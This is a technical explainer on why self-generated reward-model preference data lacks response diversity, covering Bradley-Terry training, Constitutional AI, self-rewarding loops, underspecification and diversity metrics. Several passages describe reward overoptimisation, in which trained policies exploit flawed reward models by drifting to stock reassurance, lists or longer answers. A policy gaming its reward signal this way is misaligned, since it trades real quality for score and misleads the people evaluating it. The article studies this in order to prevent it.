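# Response Diversity in Self-Generated Reward-Model Data: Why It Runs Short and How to Increase It

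## How a model's own responses become reward-model training data

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another language model has labelled the better one, adjusting the reward model until its scores agree with the labels. They then use the scores to train the language model that writes the responses, called the policy. When people do the labelling, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human labelling is slow and expensive, so since 2022 developers have also used language models to label responses. In self-labelled data, language models supply both the responses and the labels, and often a single model supplies both.

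A comparison gives information only about how its two responses differ. Response diversity is how much the responses to one prompt differ in content, approach, values or quality, beyond wording. Language models tend to give much the same answer when asked the same thing several times, so a dataset with hundreds of thousands of comparisons can cover relatively few kinds of answer.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

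The unit of training data is the preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The label is relative and the reward model's score is a single number, so training needs a rule that turns scores into predictions about labels. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

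Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If they are 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that A wins is sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard training objective, which is to choose the reward model's parameters to maximise the average of log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the dataset. In the example above, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the label favours A, and 1.31 if it favours B. Training adjusts the two scores in proportion to 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so it makes a larger correction when the label contradicts the model's prediction. Every term in the average compares two responses in the dataset, so the score of a kind of response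 that no one sampled depends entirely on how the reward model generalises from the others.

### One prompt through the pipeline

The self-labelled pipeline starts with a collection of prompts, which may come from users, paid writers or a language model. One prompt might be "I'm struggling with a loss", an example from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). The responses and numbers in this example are invented.

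The policy now generates a candidate set, the responses from which the pair will come. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. In independent sampling, the software generates each response this way without using the earlier ones. Suppose this produces response A, a condolence with advice to rest and talk to a friend, and response B, a shorter condolence that ends by asking what happened.

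A language model acting as judge then receives the prompt, the two responses and an instruction about what makes a response better. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.8 to A being better and 0.2 to B. The developers can round this to "A is better" or keep the 0.8 as a soft label. If the reward model is trained on this pair alone with the soft label, training converges when sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) equals 0.8, which is a score difference of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. In practice, the reward model has to fit many other pairs at the same time.

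In the last step, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In Pace and colleagues' formulation, the algorithm maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and a larger β penalises that movement more heavily. If the reward model gives higher scores to condolences with practical advice, the policy will write more of them. The reward model scores everything the policy writes, including kinds of response that never appeared in a training pair, and no judge checks those scores.

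Responses A and B are on-policy, meaning they come from the policy that the reward model will be used to train. Responses from another model, a person or a much earlier version of the policy are off-policy. The argument for on-policy data is that the reward model will score the policy's own responses, so it should be trained to tell them apart. However, the pairs become less representative of the policy's responses as optimisation changes the policy. On-policy data also limits diversity, because if the policy nearly always answers a prompt in one way, the two responses in a pair will nearly always be similar.

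### Constitutional AI, self-rewarding models and SynPO

Anthropic published the first well-known pipeline of this kind in December 2022, in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Bai and colleagues wanted a model that refuses harmful requests and explains why, without using human labels of harmfulness. They first fine-tuned a model on its own revised answers, then had it write two responses to each of 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour. A language model had written 140,335 of those prompts. A separate feedback model received each pair of responses as a multiple-choice question, along with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and its probabilities for options (A) and (B) became soft labels. Bai and colleagues mixed these pairs with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model (which they call a preference model) on the mixture,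 and optimised the policy against it. Crowdworkers found the resulting policy more harmless than policies trained on human feedback alone.

Reinforcement learning started from the same model that wrote the pairs. Bai and colleagues suspected this would help, because the policy's responses would resemble the reward model's training data "at least during early phases of RL", but they report no comparison with off-policy pairs.

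When Bai and colleagues had the feedback model write out its reasoning before answering, its probabilities bunched near 0 and 1, and policies trained on these labels drifted towards extreme responses. They clamped the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, which improved the policies' behaviour. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.6 corresponds to a score difference of only 0.41, so no single comparison could push two scores far apart. Long training still led some policies to answer most hostile prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This is overoptimisation, where training keeps raising the reward model's score after true quality has stopped improving or begun to fall.

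A little over a year later, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the separate reward model. They started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had a version of Llama 2 70B fine-tuned on the answers alone grade responses, and kept only the gradings whose scores ranked the responses as human annotators had. For each new prompt, the model wrote four candidates at temperature 0.7 and scored each from 0 to 5 three times, and the average became the final score. Yuan and colleagues paired the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest, discarding the pair if the scores were equal. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which directly trains the policy to raise the probability of the better response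 relative to the worse one. The improved model wrote and graded the candidates for the next round.

The first round supplied 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 picks the winner, rose from 9.94 per cent for the first model in the series to 20.44 per cent for the third. That result measures the model as a policy, but Yuan and colleagues also report that it became a better grader of responses. This is closer to a claim about reward modelling, though the grader is the policy itself under a different instruction. They call the four candidates "diverse", but the candidates differ only because tokens are sampled at random. Under the rule about equal scores, a prompt contributes no pairs when the judge gives all four candidates the same score, however different they are in substance.

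Both of these pipelines used model-written prompts. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynPO, which trains the model to write a prompt from three keywords. Each round, the model writes 50,000 prompts using keywords from paragraphs of web text. SynPO also builds its pairs differently, using a copy of the model trained to improve responses. The improved version of the current policy's response is the winner, and the original, untrained policy's response to the same prompt is the loser. SynPO keeps only the pairs with a large quality gap, as measured by a scoring model.

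SynPO trains the policy directly, using an objective called SimPO that keeps the Bradley-Terry form. SimPO replaces the reward model's score with the policy's own log-probability for the response, averaged over its tokens and multiplied by a constant, and subtracts a margin from the difference between the two responses' scores. Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 6.6 to 34.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 5.4 to 32.1 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Dong and colleagues also tried sampling five responses per prompt and pairing the best with the worst, but this reached only 11.6 and 14.2 per cent. The part of SynPO that improves responses had learned from 18,000 answers by GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model at the time, so the gap can't be attributed to more varied responses.

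### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still studying the self-rewarding loop. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classes this kind of repeated DPO as an on-policy method, and describes a successor, Meta-Rewarding, that also trains the judge by having the model grade its own judgments. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) builds on the same three steps of generating, scoring and training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) mathematically analyzes a simplified loop in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current policy. This reward makes the theory tractable, but it also shifts probability towards responses the policy already found likely, so the loop is unlikely to produce varied responses.

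Published recipes for whole models rely more on other models' responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its family of open models, describes 200,000 DPO prompts for the reasoning model. Qwen3 32B wrote the better response to each prompt, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the worse one. All the responses are off-policy, and no judge compares them, so the labels rest on the assumption that the larger model's response is better. In the developers' earlier method, a judge rated responses from a varied pool of models, but they found few open reasoning models to build such a pool from. For the non-reasoning version, which did have a pool, they added judge-labelled pairs to the large-against-small pairs and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses the reasoning pairs for a different model. All these results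 are for policies trained with DPO.

Work on trained scorers shows the same tendency. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a strong "gold-standard" judge labels responses, and smaller judges learn from its labels and then serve as reward models in policy training. The roughly 164,000 training examples are off-policy so that the judges will generalise beyond one policy. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses existing preference pairs to train a reward model that writes a list of criteria and then scores each response against it.

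Companies that do not publish their training recipes disclose less. When Anthropic announced *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), the document that now guides the training of its Claude models, it wrote that Claude uses the document to construct synthetic training data, including "rankings of possible responses". So a leading developer still has its model rank responses for training. The announcement does not specify whether a separate reward model learns from the rankings, or how much the ranked responses differ.

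### Variety in prompts, in responses and in labellers

Preference data can be diverse in its prompts, in the responses to each prompt, or in the people or judges who label them. Papers often measure one of these and speak of diversity in general. Dong and colleagues, for instance, computed how similar each of 1,000 SynPO prompts was to the rest and found them less alike than the prompts in three other datasets. They also claim more diverse responses, but they measured similarity only among the prompts. The 16 principles in Constitutional AI added variety to the labelling, since they changed the grounds on which the feedback model chose between two responses but not the responses themselves.

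The grief prompt shows why response diversity needs separate attention. Zhang and colleagues imagine two groups of users. One group would like a reply that affirms their faith ("May the love and support of your faith bring you strength..."), and the other would like a secular one ("Remember that healing takes time..."). Suppose the policy writes the religious reply once in a hundred samples. About 2 per cent of independently sampled pairs will then contain one reply of each kind. In nearly all the rest, both replies are secular, so a religious labeller has to choose on some other basis, perhaps warmth or length. The label accurately records that choice, but not the labeller's preference for a religious reply, because neither reply was religious.

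More labellers, even from more backgrounds, would not help. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PRISM, a dataset whose labellers are demographically balanced, and found that standard training methods still could not learn preferences along two broad dimensions of human values, because the candidate responses were too alike. The same problem arises when a model is the judge. Its developers can instruct it to prefer whatever a religious user would prefer, but that instruction gives it no basis for choosing between two secular replies.

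Showing labellers both replies does not settle whose preference should win. If half choose each, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula to give each response a single score will learn to rate the two replies equally. To serve the two groups differently, developers need a method that accounts for who is asking, and it too must learn from pairs that contain both the religious and the secular reply.

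## What a reward model cannot learn from similar responses

A label comparing two secular condolences gives no information about how a religious one would have been judged. More generally, a label gives no information about the effect of any property that both responses share. The Bradley-Terry formula shows what the reward model fails to learn from such pairs, and what it learns instead.

### Training changes only the weights on features that differ

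Theorists usually study this with a simplified reward model that represents each response as a list of numbers, its features φ. The model multiplies each feature by a weight from a second list, θ, and adds the products to get the score, θ·φ. In a language model, the features are the internal activations that feed into the last layer. Few of them have a clear meaning, but for illustration we can imagine one feature for religious content and another for length.

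For responses A and B, let x = φ(A) − φ(B), the list of differences between them. The predicted probability that A wins is sigmoid(θ·x), and each training step changes the weights in proportion to

(y − sigmoid(θ·x)) · x

where y is the label: 1 if A won, 0 if B won, or a soft label in between. The bracket is a single number, the error in the prediction. Because it multiplies x, a weight changes only when the two responses differ on its feature. If both condolences are secular, the entry in x for religious content is zero and the weight on religious content stays put, whatever the label. A million such pairs would leave it where it started. Many developers also add a term that pulls all weights towards zero, in which case it ends at zero, but that value tells you nothing about anyone's preferences either.

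The simple case is a feature that never differs within pairs. Often two features do differ within pairs, but always together, and the reward model then learns a specific but incorrect preference.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose responses vary in length and accuracy, each measured relative to its average. The labellers care only about accuracy, so the true weights on length and accuracy are (0, 1). The policy's longer responses are also more accurate, and the two responses in every training pair differ by one unit on both features, so every difference lies along (1, 1).

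The true score difference in each pair is 1, so the better response wins 73 per cent of the time. Any two weights that add up to 1 predict this, including (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and even (5, −4). They all fit the data equally well, so the training procedure determines which weights the model learns. If both weights start at zero, every step changes them by the same amount, and training stops at (0.5, 0.5). This solution also has the smallest sum of squared weights, so a penalty on large weights favours it too.

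The reward model now correctly predicts every pair of the familiar kind, including pairs the developers held back for testing, but two new responses show the error.

| Response | Length | Accuracy | True value | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very long and inaccurate | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Average length and accurate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The reward model gives the bad response a 62 per cent chance of beating the good one. The true figure is 12 per cent.

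A pair along (1, −1), in which the longer response is less accurate, would help where more pairs along (1, 1) would not. Its true score difference is −1, so the longer response should win 27 per cent of the time. The weights must now add up to 1, and the first minus the second must equal −1, which leaves only (0, 1). This assumes that the training data gives the 27 per cent accurately, either as a soft label or through many labels on such pairs. A single win-or-lose label would favour the wrong response about a quarter of the time, and even a correct label would push the weights too far apart.

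### The bound on what comparisons can teach

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a general version of this for linear reward models with fixed features and Bradley-Terry labels. They summarise the n training pairs in a matrix, Σ, which is the average of x·xᵀ over the pairs. It is the covariance of the feature differences, and it records which directions the pairs differ along and by how much. Write Δ for the learned weights minus the true ones, and d for the number of features. With probability at least 1 − δ,

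√(Δᵀ(Σ + λI)Δ) ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²)

C is a constant, B caps the size of the weights, and λ is a small positive number that covers the case where some directions are missing from Σ. γ shrinks as the permitted scores get more extreme, because the label on a very lopsided pair is nearly always the same and so carries little information.

As n grows, the first term on the right shrinks, which sounds like a guarantee that enough data will give the right weights. But with λ set to zero, the left side is just the root-mean-square error in score differences over the training pairs themselves. In the worked example, Δ is (0.5, −0.5) and every x is (1, 1), so this error is exactly zero while the ranking of the two new responses is backwards. (Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to sum to zero, which the example ignores, but the geometry is the same.)

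The bound also implies that if a share p of the n pairs differ along (1, −1), the squared error in that direction falls in proportion to 1/(np). The size of the dataset therefore matters only through np, the number of comparisons that contain that difference. In the grief example, 2 per cent of independently sampled pairs contained one religious and one secular reply, so a dataset of 100,000 comparisons on prompts like that would hold about 2,000 that bear on the choice between them.

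A policy trained on the fitted scores can perform badly no matter how many comparisons there are. Zhu and colleagues show this with four responses whose true values are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. Labellers compare the first with the second n − 1 times, and the second with the third once. That single label is wrong about 27 per cent of the time. When it is, the fitted model overrates a feature that the first two responses share, so a policy that picks the highest-scoring response picks one of them and loses at least 1.0 compared with the best choice. The expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n because the extra comparisons are all between the first two responses. These share the overrated feature, so comparing them gives no information about its weight.

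The proposed remedy is pessimism, which lowers a response's score to the extent that the score depends on directions the data covers poorly. In the four-response case, this brings the loss down towards zero as n grows. The most useful detail, I think, is that the best response appears in no comparison. It differs from the third response in one feature, and the first and second differ in exactly that feature, so the data covers the difference without containing the best response. At least when the reward is linear, a dataset can leave out some kinds of response as long as its pairs cover every kind of difference between responses.

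### Neural reward models and underspecification

Real reward models are nonlinear, and developers usually train all their layers, so the features change too. Zhu and colleagues extend the bound to nonlinear rewards by replacing feature differences with differences in the reward's gradient, but this adds a curvature term that does not shrink with more data. They leave open whether this term can be removed. The guarantee is therefore weaker for neural networks than in the linear case, and experiments must test whether similar data really leaves the reward model undetermined.

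In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies of each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The models in each set of 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4 per cent on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2 per cent on a dialogue task called Helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

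The agreement did not hold for new responses. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled 16 responses to a prompt and took the one each reward model scored highest. Two reward models from different pretraining runs selected different responses more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. The response one model selected also scored much lower under reward models from other runs. Training a policy against one reward model made the rankings diverge further, especially with a weak KL penalty.

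This is called underspecification. The data and the training objective allow many models that do equally well on familiar examples but behave differently elsewhere. In the worked example, these models were the line of weights that add up to 1, and starting at zero determined which one training produced. In a neural network, the random seed does this.

Eisenstein and colleagues did not vary how much the paired responses differed, so their experiment does not show that more varied pairs would have made the reward models agree. Their preference data also came from people, and other models had written the dialogue responses. The experiment does show that held-out accuracy cannot be used to detect the problem. If the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, they lack the same kinds of differences that the training pairs lack.

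### Near-identical responses and noisy labels

So far we have assumed that the labels are sampled from the labellers' true preferences. This is harder to justify when a model labels its own responses, especially when those responses are similar.

*Diverse Preference Learning* gives the simplest case.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that a person with no strong preference between two synonyms will choose each about half the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts the same. If the true score difference between two responses is 0.1 instead of 1, the better one wins 52.5 per cent of the time. By the standard formula for the information in a yes-or-no outcome, a developer then needs about 80 times as many labels to estimate the underlying weight equally well.

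Noise of this kind wastes labels but does not mislead the reward model, because the errors cancel out over enough pairs. A judge that breaks near-ties by an irrelevant rule is worse. Language-model judges tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, which is why Eisenstein and colleagues ran their own judge on both orderings, and many also favour longer answers. These biases only slightly affect the verdict when the responses differ in substance, but they can decide it when the responses are nearly the same. A bias towards length then consistently trains the reward model to favour longer answers.

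*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in generative reward models, which write an evaluation before naming a winner. A preference may depend on only a few differences between two responses. If training rewards only the right verdict, the model can learn to predict it from length or formatting and then write criteria to fit. The *RIGHTDIFF* method makes the model list the differences and mark each as material or immaterial before it writes any criteria. The model is rewarded only when the verdict is right and the listed differences match verified ones. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.1 per cent on RM-Bench, a test of whether style sways a reward model, against 74.4 for the best other model compared. The method helps a reward model use the difference that matters, but only if the two responses contain such a difference.

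If near-identical pairs are noisy, one option is to discard them. Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *SeRA*, for policies trained directly on preferences with DPO and similar methods. They worried that a fixed preference dataset teaches a policy incidental patterns, such as that winners tend to be longer. For each pair, they computed a margin, which is the increase in the winner's log-probability during training minus the increase in the loser's, and they dropped the pairs with small margins.

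Ko and colleagues tested the effect on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, using the public dataset UltraFeedback. When they trained on every pair, the policy's implicit rewards (the log-probability gains that DPO treats as scores) correlated with both GPT-4's quality ratings and response length. After they filtered the pairs by implicit-reward margin, the rewards still correlated with the ratings but depended much less on length. Selecting pairs by the gap in GPT-4's ratings did not remove the length effect, which fits with GPT-4 having a length bias of its own. Ko and colleagues also derive a bound in which error grows with the distance between the estimated and true preference probabilities. DPO treats every label as certain, so ambiguous pairs widen that distance.

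This is good evidence that ambiguous pairs do harm, but the worked example shows a weakness in the filter. A model with weights (0.5, 0.5) gives a pair along (1, −1) a margin of exactly zero, so a filter on the model's own margins would discard the one kind of pair that could correct the model. A small margin can mean either that the responses hardly differ or that they differ in a way the model has not yet learned to score. In their reinforcement-learning stage, Chen and colleagues instead kept the pairs that their model judged correctly in only two to six of eight attempts. They could do this because they had already removed pairs whose original label differed from a much larger model's judgment.

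### When the generator and the judge are the same model

Suppose a model has learned the wrong date for a treaty. It will give that date in nearly every response, so few pairs of responses will differ on the date and the reward model will learn little about it. Developers can create a pair that differs by adding a response with the right date from another source. But if the same model judges that pair, it may mark the correct response as the mistaken one, which would train the reward model to favor the wrong date.

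More varied responses can make a reward model worse when the judge shares the generator's errors. Variety gives the judge more to decide, so the reward model's quality depends on how accurately it judges. The risk is smallest where judging is easier than writing, such as when the judge can run a program or check a sum, and largest where both rely on the same memorized knowledge.

There is little direct evidence on this. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It replaced the self-judge in a self-rewarding loop with Auto-J, a separate model built for judging. The policy was Llama 3.1 8B, trained with DPO. The 6-billion-parameter Auto-J gave about the same results as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version gave clearly better ones. The larger Auto-J may have done better because it didn't share the policy's errors, but it may also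 have been a stronger judge. The smaller Auto-J was just as independent of the policy and brought no gain. The results do suggest that self-judging has no special advantage to offset its risks.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run overrated one another's top choices, compared with reward models from other runs, even though each was fine-tuned with a different seed. If sharing a pretraining run is enough to align the errors of separately fine-tuned reward models, a generator and judge that are the same model probably share errors too. Extending the result to self-labelling is an inference, because the study compared reward models only with one another. Averaging the scores of five reward models from different pretraining runs gave better policies than using one, but faults that all five shared remained.

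### How pairs converge over rounds of self-training

In a self-rewarding loop, each round's policy writes the next round's responses, so a loss of variety carries over from one round to the next. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) traces this loss to the training objective. A policy that maximises only reward should put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. The KL penalty counteracts this, but the policy can still collapse if the penalty's weight, β, is small, and raising β keeps the policy closer to a starting model that people like less.

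Wang and colleagues measured this effect on the pairs by running Yuan and colleagues' procedure for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B. They used GPT-4o mini to score the winners and losers in every round, which kept the scoring standard fixed. The score gap between winner and loser shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two became steadily more alike. The gap may have shrunk partly because scores on a five-point scale bunch together as they near the top, but that would not explain why the representations converged.

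Wang and colleagues also prove that a DPO update shrinks towards zero as the representations of the two responses converge. The update is the product of two factors. The first depends on how confidently the policy already separates the pair, and it always lies between 0 and 1. The second is the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, which is at most a constant times the distance between the responses' representations. The proof assumes that each response corresponds to exactly one representation and that gradients vary smoothly with it. For a linear reward model, the same conclusion follows directly, because the update is a multiple of the difference between the two representations.

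In practice the loop slowed down but did not stop. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 6.0 per cent before self-rewarding and rose to 11.0, 15.7, 17.1 and 19.7 per cent over four rounds. On Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, scores peaked in the third round and fell slightly in the fourth. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) reports a more severe case, also with on-policy DPO. Winning and losing responses became nearly indistinguishable, and the policy's accuracy at telling them apart collapsed on newly generated pairs. The remedy was to keep the checkpoint with the largest reward margin.

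Wang and colleagues address this by taking the two responses from different stages of training. The rejected response usually comes from the original model, and the chosen one can come from a temporary model trained one step ahead. This method reached a win rate of 29.4 per cent after two rounds, which took about as much computation as four rounds of the ordinary loop. With older rejected responses but no temporary model, the win rate was 29.1 per cent after four rounds, so most of the benefit comes from the rejected responses.

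This restores the size of the difference between responses, which the DPO update depends on, but adds much less variety to the ways they differ. Every pair now compares an early response with a later one, so all the changes from training, good or bad, appear together. In the worked example, this lengthens the steps along (1, 1) without adding any along (1, −1). The average answer on AlpacaEval grew from 1,324 to 2,063 characters under the method. Length does not account for the gain, since the length-corrected win rate was still 27.9 per cent, against 19.9 for the ordinary loop. But a separate reward model trained on such pairs would have little evidence of which changes made the later responses better.

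### Does the reward model need to judge responses the policy never writes?

One could reasonably object that on-policy sampling already supplies the right amount of variety, and that adding more uses labels on responses that will never occur. On this view, a reward model exists to score one policy's responses. If that policy never writes a very long, inaccurate answer, the wrong score for such an answer does no damage. If its responses vary only along (1, 1), the weights (0.5, 0.5) rank them perfectly.

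Training against the reward model makes the responses it overrates more common, so a response that is rare now may not stay rare. Under the KL-penalised objective, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the weight of the KL penalty, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the policy writes a response once in 10,000 samples, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1 point above all the others. About one in 5,000 pairs of independent samples will include it, so it will probably never reach the labellers. With β at 0.1, its probability is multiplied by about 22,000 relative to the others, and it ends up as roughly 69 per cent of what the policy writes.

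Eisenstein and colleagues saw shifts of this kind in trained policies. In the Helpfulness data, about 8 per cent of both winning and losing responses were in list format, so the labels did not favour lists overall. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. On the Reddit task, winning summaries were only slightly longer than losing ones, yet the trained policy's summaries doubled in length. Both shifts occurred even when the reward was an average over five reward models, because all five had extrapolated in the same direction. The preference pairs did not come from the policies being trained, so some of the mismatch between the pairs and the policies' responses existed before training began. On-policy pairs would have reduced that part.

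A stronger KL penalty limits the damage. With β at 1, the same rare response would become only 2.7 times as likely and would remain rare. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a practical form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy close to responses the data covers. The penalty also limits how far the policy can improve, even where the reward model is right.

The other defence is to collect new pairs as the policy changes. Once the overrated response makes up 69 per cent of the output, about 43 per cent of new pairs will compare it with another kind of response, and a competent judge can correct the score quickly. This works well if the developers act while the policy still writes both kinds. If they wait until 99.9 per cent of its output is the overrated response, only one new pair in 500 will compare the two, so they will have the original shortage again and a worse policy.

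The objection is right that variety has no value for its own sake. A response that the policy would not write under any plausible amount of optimisation teaches the reward model little that is useful. The pairs worth collecting differ in ways that are rare in the policy's current output but that training could make common.

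## Measuring how varied a set of responses is

Before paying for labels, developers can generate candidate sets for a few hundred prompts and measure how much the responses in each set differ. If the responses are nearly uniform, developers can change the generation method before spending money on labels. But responses can differ in wording, meaning, claims, values or quality, and each common measure captures only some of these differences.

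### Distinct n-grams measure wording

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The simplest measure of wording, distinct-n, pools all the responses to a prompt and divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. Long texts reuse common words, so they score low. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) tries to correct for this by dividing by the number of different n-grams that random drawing would produce:

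EAD = U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

Here U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number, and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, average the result over n from 1 to 5.

The correction is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 14,400 tokens of text (16 responses of 900 tokens), the denominator is about 13,400, only 7 per cent below the token count. Real text repeats common words far more often than random sampling would, so EAD can still fall as responses get longer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) raises the vocabulary size to the power n, which removes almost all of the correction for n above 1. EAD values from papers that use different formulas are therefore not comparable.

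EAD detects repeated phrasing, but it gives a high score to two condolences that offer the same advice in different words. It also counts repetition inside a single response, so a set of very different stories can score low if each one repeats its own phrases.

### Embedding distance and contradiction scores

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. Mean pairwise embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs in the set (120 pairs for 16 responses). This distance changes little when a response is reworded, but it also changes little when two long responses differ only in the date they give for a treaty. Embedding models also have a maximum input length, and software often cuts off any text beyond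 it, so differences late in a long response may not affect the distance.

A contradiction score works better for the treaty date example. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair of responses, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication and average the result over both orders. The set's score is 1 minus the mean across pairs. A score near 0 means the responses imply one another, 1 means they are neutral, and anything above 1 means contradictions outweigh implications.

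These classifiers learn from single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compare each sentence in one response with the sentence in the same position in the other. Two responses that make the same points in a different order can therefore look unrelated. The score also captures little about differences in values. A religious condolence neither implies nor contradicts a secular one, so the pair would score about 1, as would two secular condolences with different advice.

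### Computing the Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced a measure that gives the effective number of dissimilar items in a set. For n responses, put the similarity of every pair into an n × n matrix, divide it by n, and find the eigenvalues λ, which will sum to 1. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

For example, if four responses form two pairs of duplicates with no similarity between the pairs, the matrix has two blocks of ones, and dividing it by 4 gives eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The sum is log 2, so the score is 2.0. With three duplicates and one unrelated response, the eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the score is about 1.75. Both sets contain two kinds of response, but the second scores lower because it is less balanced.

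| Four responses | Vendi score | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Three duplicates, one unrelated | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| All slightly different (every similarity 0.8) | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Two pairs of duplicates | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| All unrelated | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The second and third rows show a weakness of the Vendi score. Four mildly different responses score slightly higher than a set with one completely different response, although only the latter can supply a pair with a large difference. Mean distance ranks the two sets in the opposite order. As Karouzos and colleagues point out, agreement between the Vendi score and mean distance is not independent confirmation when both use the same embeddings.

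Mean distance has a different weakness in large datasets. If a dataset contains k equally common and unrelated kinds of text, the mean distance is roughly 1 − 1/k, so going from 10 kinds to 50 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.98, while the Vendi score rises from 10 to 50. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding measures on datasets that separately varied the number of categories, the balance between them and how far apart they were. On Wikipedia sentences, Graph Entropy had the highest average rank correlation with the true order of diversity, at 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean distance did worse than both, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

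However, each of their datasets held 10,000 single sentences, so the ranking may not carry over to 16 long responses. Mean distance tracked the number of categories reasonably well with one embedding model and poorly with two others.

### Why one measure is not enough

Karouzos and colleagues applied all four measures to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, sampling 16 responses per prompt. They removed the reasoning and measured only the answers. The table compares the base model, before any post-training, with the final reasoning model on story writing and on PRISM, the dataset of value-laden conversations.

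| Measure | Stories, base | Stories, reasoning | PRISM, base | PRISM, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD (wording) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Embedding distance (meaning) | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Contradiction score (claims) | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| Vendi score (out of 16) | 6.9 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

The stories had become much more alike in meaning, but a developer who measured only wording would conclude that they had become more than three times as varied. Some of the rise in EAD may come from less repetition within each story, since base models often repeat themselves, but that would not make the stories differ more from one another.

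The contradiction score hardly changed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the reasoning model still takes different positions on PRISM's contested topics or merely because its answers are inconsistent. In fiction, contradictions don't guarantee variety, because two stories can contradict each other on every detail and still share a plot.

### Coverage and the spread of judge scores

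None of these measures shows which kinds of response are missing. Karouzos and colleagues note that a model could keep a high diversity score while losing particular viewpoints, or score low while keeping the ones that matter. Coverage measures this directly. The developer names a kind of response, such as a condolence that affirms the user's faith, and calculates the share of candidate sets that contain at least one.

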